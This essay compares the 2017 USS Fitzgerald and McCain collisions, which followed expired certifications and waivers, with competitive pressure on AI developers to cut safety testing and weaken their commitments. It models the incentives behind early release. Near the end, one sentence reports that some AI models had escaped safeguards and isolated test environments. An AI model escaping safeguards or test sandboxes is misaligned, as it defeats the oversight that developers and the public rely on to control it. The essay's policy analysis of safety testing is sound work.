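On June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald was crossing a busy sea lane at night. Its crew failed to tell two nearby vessels apart, and the ship collided with a container ship, the ACX Crystal. Seven sailors died. On August 21, near Singapore, the bridge crew of another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, accidentally moved steering control to a different console and believed the steering had failed. The ship turned in front of a tanker, the Alnic MC, and the collision killed ten sailors.

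WTKR's *Navy ships in deadly collisions had lengthy training lapses* (2017) gives GAO's count of the two ships' expired certifications on June 26, nine days after the first collision and eight weeks before the second. Subtracting the ten warfare areas from the total gives the last row:

| Expired certifications | Fitzgerald | McCain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Warfare areas | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
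| The rest | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

When the warfare figures first came out, the Navy objected that GAO had focused on advanced warfighting and left out 12 lower-level certifications, on which its Pacific ships did better. The Navy would not give CNN documents on those 12, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The fuller count suggests that the objection was fair for the McCain, which was up to date on all but one of the 12, but much weaker for the Fitzgerald, whose seamanship certification was also ten months out of date.

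The Navy was right that some of the lapses had little to do with steering a ship. The McCain's cruise missile certification had expired 28 months earlier, but renewing it would not have trained the crew to use the steering consoles.

The unexpired certifications were a problem too. All four Navy ships that had serious accidents in the Pacific that year held current navigation certifications, but the US Navy judged the tests behind them inadequate. Assessors relied heavily on checklists and did not test whether the bridge and the combat information center, where sailors track other vessels, could work together to avoid a collision. When assessors examined the Fitzgerald in February 2017, they noted poor communication in most of the individual exercises but did not mention the pattern in their summary.

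Demand for ships had also shortened the tests. To get destroyers in Yokosuka back to work quickly after maintenance, the Navy held the first navigation check on the first day of sea trials and the final certification at the end of the same voyage. Sailors also got quick approval. Two members of the McCain's bridge crew were on loan from another ship, and their qualifications for the McCain dated from the day they arrived.

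The Navy gave some certifications too easily, and it let ships sail after others had expired. The second mistake shows the effect of pressure more clearly, because it involved no inflated ratings. Commanders could see that the certifications had lapsed, so better records would not have helped unless someone had been willing to keep a ship in port.

The extent to which the lapses caused the collisions is harder to determine, because almost every ship in Japan had some lapses and most of those ships did not hit anything. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, still blamed the Navy as well as the crews. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* gives a lack of effective oversight as the probable cause of the McCain collision. For the Fitzgerald collision, the NTSB ranked the bridge team's failure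 to take early action first and listed the Navy's weak oversight of schedules, training and fatigue as a contributing factor.

### What changed after the collisions

The Navy canceled all the risk plans in October 2017. According to the US Navy (2019), any operation outside the surface force's rules now required notice to a four-star fleet commander. This made waivers harder to get and made it easier to identify who had allowed one.

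Pendleton (2018), in *Navy and Marine Corps*, reported that the share of expired certifications on cruisers and destroyers in Japan fell from 41 percent in September 2017 to 9 percent in November 2018. On ships in operational status, it was below 3 percent. Stars and Stripes (2018) described a fall from 41 to 3 percent, but this compares all the ships with only the operational ones. The drop to 9 percent is the fair comparison, and is still a large improvement in 14 months. Pendleton gave much of the credit to extra resources for the training group, but many sailors he met on two ships still described heavy workloads and 100-hour weeks.

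Passing more tests did not necessarily mean that officers had become better at driving ships. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019) notes that Navy inspectors who spot-checked officers after the collisions had concerns about the ship-driving skills of more than 80 percent of them. The Navy had no plan to repeat the checks routinely. Senior officials thought it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the new training had produced more capable captains.

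The Navy later adopted all four of GAO's recommendations. Each year it now assesses more than 1,500 officers before any refresher training, so the results reflect what they can already do. GAO's follow-up does not give the scores, so outsiders still can't tell how much skill has improved.

### A simple model

A person deciding whether to certify a ship or a model early has something to gain from saying yes and something to lose if it goes wrong. If only self-interest counts, that person will certify now when:

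gain from certifying now > chance of a failure traced to the certifier × the certifier's own loss

Suppose, for illustration, that certifying early brings a gain of 10 but risks a loss of 500. If the chance of that loss is 1 percent, the expected loss is 5, so the certifier says yes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is 15, so the certifier waits. The expected loss equals the gain at 2 percent.

The formula leaves out everyone else's losses. If a collision would also cause the crew and their families a loss of 50,000 on the same scale, a 1 percent chance of collision adds an expected loss of 500. The certifier still gains by saying yes, unless conscience or a rule prevents it.

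The chance in the formula is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the chance that somebody traces it to the certifier. Suppose a ship has a 6 percent chance of an accident. If investigators would identify the responsible officer half the time, the officer's risk is 3 percent, and the ship stays in port. If approval passes through so many hands that they would identify the officer only one time in six, the risk is 1 percent, and the ship sails with the same crew. This is a good reason to require a named senior officer to approve each waiver.

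Fear of blame did not stop the Navy from granting waivers, although commanders turned out to be risking their posts. By the time of the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2020), the Navy had removed or was removing the commanders of the squadron, the strike group and the fleet. They had probably underestimated the chance of an accident, which is easy to do after a run of safe voyages. If each voyage had a 3 percent chance of disaster, ten in a row would still end safely about 74 percent of the time, and a commander who took those ten voyages as proof that the risk was under 2 percent would be mistaken.

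Commanders also had warnings they could have used to correct their estimates. The Fitzgerald had come dangerously close to other vessels at least three times in the weeks before its collision, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see*. The same post recounts that Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the Seventh Fleet, had repeatedly asked for more people, ships and training time. His superiors ignored the requests and fired him after the collisions.

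The gain from a good rating can be negative, as it was for Afghan units that expected to lose their foreign mentors if they reached the top level. For ships in Japan it was positive, because a certified or waived ship could fill a mission. A developer usually gains from a quick release too, and the size of that gain depends partly on its rivals. The next table uses the same invented scale:

| Situation | Gain | Chance | Own loss | Expected loss | Decision |
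|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10 | 1% | 500 | 5 | Release |
| Higher risk | 10 | 3% | 500 | 15 | Wait |
| Higher risk, rival about to release | 20 | 3% | 500 | 15 | Release |
| Higher risk, three companies share the blame | 10 | 3% | 167 | 5 | Release |

The model is equally dangerous in the last three rows. A rival's launch date or the prospect of shared blame changes the decision, though neither is new evidence about safety.

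### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but only days with the newer o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved complained that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called it "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

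Both articles retell the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence, based on what insiders told a journalist. The number of days is also a rough measure of how much testing was done, since automated tests can try thousands of prompts overnight and experience with older models may save time. But laboratory studies with human participants are slow, and more computers don't speed them up.

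A developer can partly avoid this problem by starting testing before the model is finished. OpenAI describes giving outside testers early versions of a model, some with fewer safeguards so that the testers could examine its underlying abilities. This gives testers more time, but the company may keep changing the model after they finish. Someone then has to check, close to the launch date, that the results still apply.

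Safety reports can also arrive too late to affect a release. British lawmakers complained about this after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and METR finished its review of Claude Opus 4.6 months after the model's public release. Outsiders who find a mistake in a late report can no longer ask the company to fix the problem before launch, though the company may still have tested the model carefully and on time.

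A developer could also approve a release with a note that staff will finish a missing test next month. That would repeat the Navy's worst habit, relying on risk plans whose only remedy was a new date.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks explicitly account for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

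Fortune (2025) reports that this clause was one of the main targets of criticism. The public announcement is an improvement on the Navy's waivers, which multiplied for two years before most people outside the service heard of them. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with few safeguards, a second such model may add little to the danger, so OpenAI could meet the condition most easily when a rival had behaved worst. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the condition.

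If several developers had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards in response to the others. One company might cut its safeguards, and a second might then cut its own to a level slightly above the first's. The first would then have less reason to restore what it removed, and each could truthfully say that it had only responded to a competitor.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave a similar reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. Version 3.4 of the policy has an appendix about commitments related to competitors.

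This argument may be correct. A pause by one company does little good if its customers quickly switch to a more dangerous product, and the company may lose the money and the advanced models that its safety researchers need. But any developer can make the same argument about its competitors, including one that wrongly believes it is more careful than they are. The argument also sets no limit on how much risk a developer should accept to keep up with competitors.

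A naval captain faces a similar problem, since headquarters may send another ship if the captain refuses. Admiral Philip Davidson, who led the Navy's review, caused controversy with remarks about this in San Diego. A spokesman told ProPublica that Davidson meant only that the Navy would replace ships unfit to sail with fit ones, and that nobody would lose their job for responsibly raising safety concerns. But in Japan in 2017, the replacement ship would almost certainly have had expired certifications too.

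The Navy could solve this by applying one standard to all its ships, because they answer to the same leaders, but AI developers have no shared leadership. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. If they are right, a rule that binds every developer would reduce the pressure more than a stricter promise from one of them.

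### Claude Mythos Preview

Developers sometimes hold a model back. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. The organizations used it to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

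Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, which suggests that developers do not always release as soon as they can. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Whether there was a practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic therefore had good reason for concern, even if the danger was less severe than some people thought.

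The restriction may still fit the simple model. Anthropic would probably have been blamed for a wave of attacks by people using its newest product, and the loss would have been large. The company also earned some credit for caution. And if its lead over the trend meant that rivals were months behind, it would have lost few customers by waiting until June. The decision would have been harder if a competitor had been due to release an equally capable model the next week.

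The general pause Anthropic announced on November 30 will be a harder test if other companies keep releasing advanced models during it. Public incidents may help by making the danger more visible. Axios reports that OpenAI and other developers were already under more scrutiny in August because some of their models had escaped safeguards and isolated test environments.

### What waiting costs

A ship kept in port can't carry out missions. The ships in Japan took part in missile defense and exercises with allies, and the people who assigned those missions did not consider them optional. But the Navy was already meeting only about 40 percent of regional commanders' requests for forces, and it could have turned down slightly more of them to give crews time to train.

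By sailing early, the Navy also lost some of the ship time it was trying to gain. At the September 2017 hearing, Senator John McCain said that repairs to the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain would cost about $600 million and that three damaged ships would be out of action for months or years. If a few weeks of training for each crew had prevented the accidents, the Navy would have lost far less money and ship time.

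Releasing an AI model later could delay large benefits. Programmers work more slowly without the model, and a researcher may take longer to find a useful drug. People can make up for some of these losses after the release, but a patient who dies before then does not benefit.

Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the risk, and waiting for a committee to meet doesn't reduce it at all. In another invented example, a model's benefits are worth $2 million a day, so a 30-day delay costs $60 million if none of the lost benefits are recovered later. The model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. If the extra month of testing and repairs would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, it would save an expected $50 million, slightly too little to justify the delay. If it would cut the chance to 0.2 percent, the expected saving would be $80 million and the delay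 would be worthwhile.

Releasing a model only to selected users can be better than releasing it to everyone or withholding it. During Project Glasswing, selected organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview for defense while most potential attackers could not use it. This works less well when millions of ordinary users would benefit from the model, or when the developer grants access based on how much customers pay.

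A developer can also wait too long. It receives only part of its model's benefit to other people, so it may hold back a useful product to avoid blame for a small risk. A medical model that would save 100 lives but cause one death could bring its developer a lawsuit over the death and little reward for the lives saved. Self-interest would make that developer too cautious, but it is more likely to make a developer not cautious enough with a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because investigators might never trace the harm to the model.
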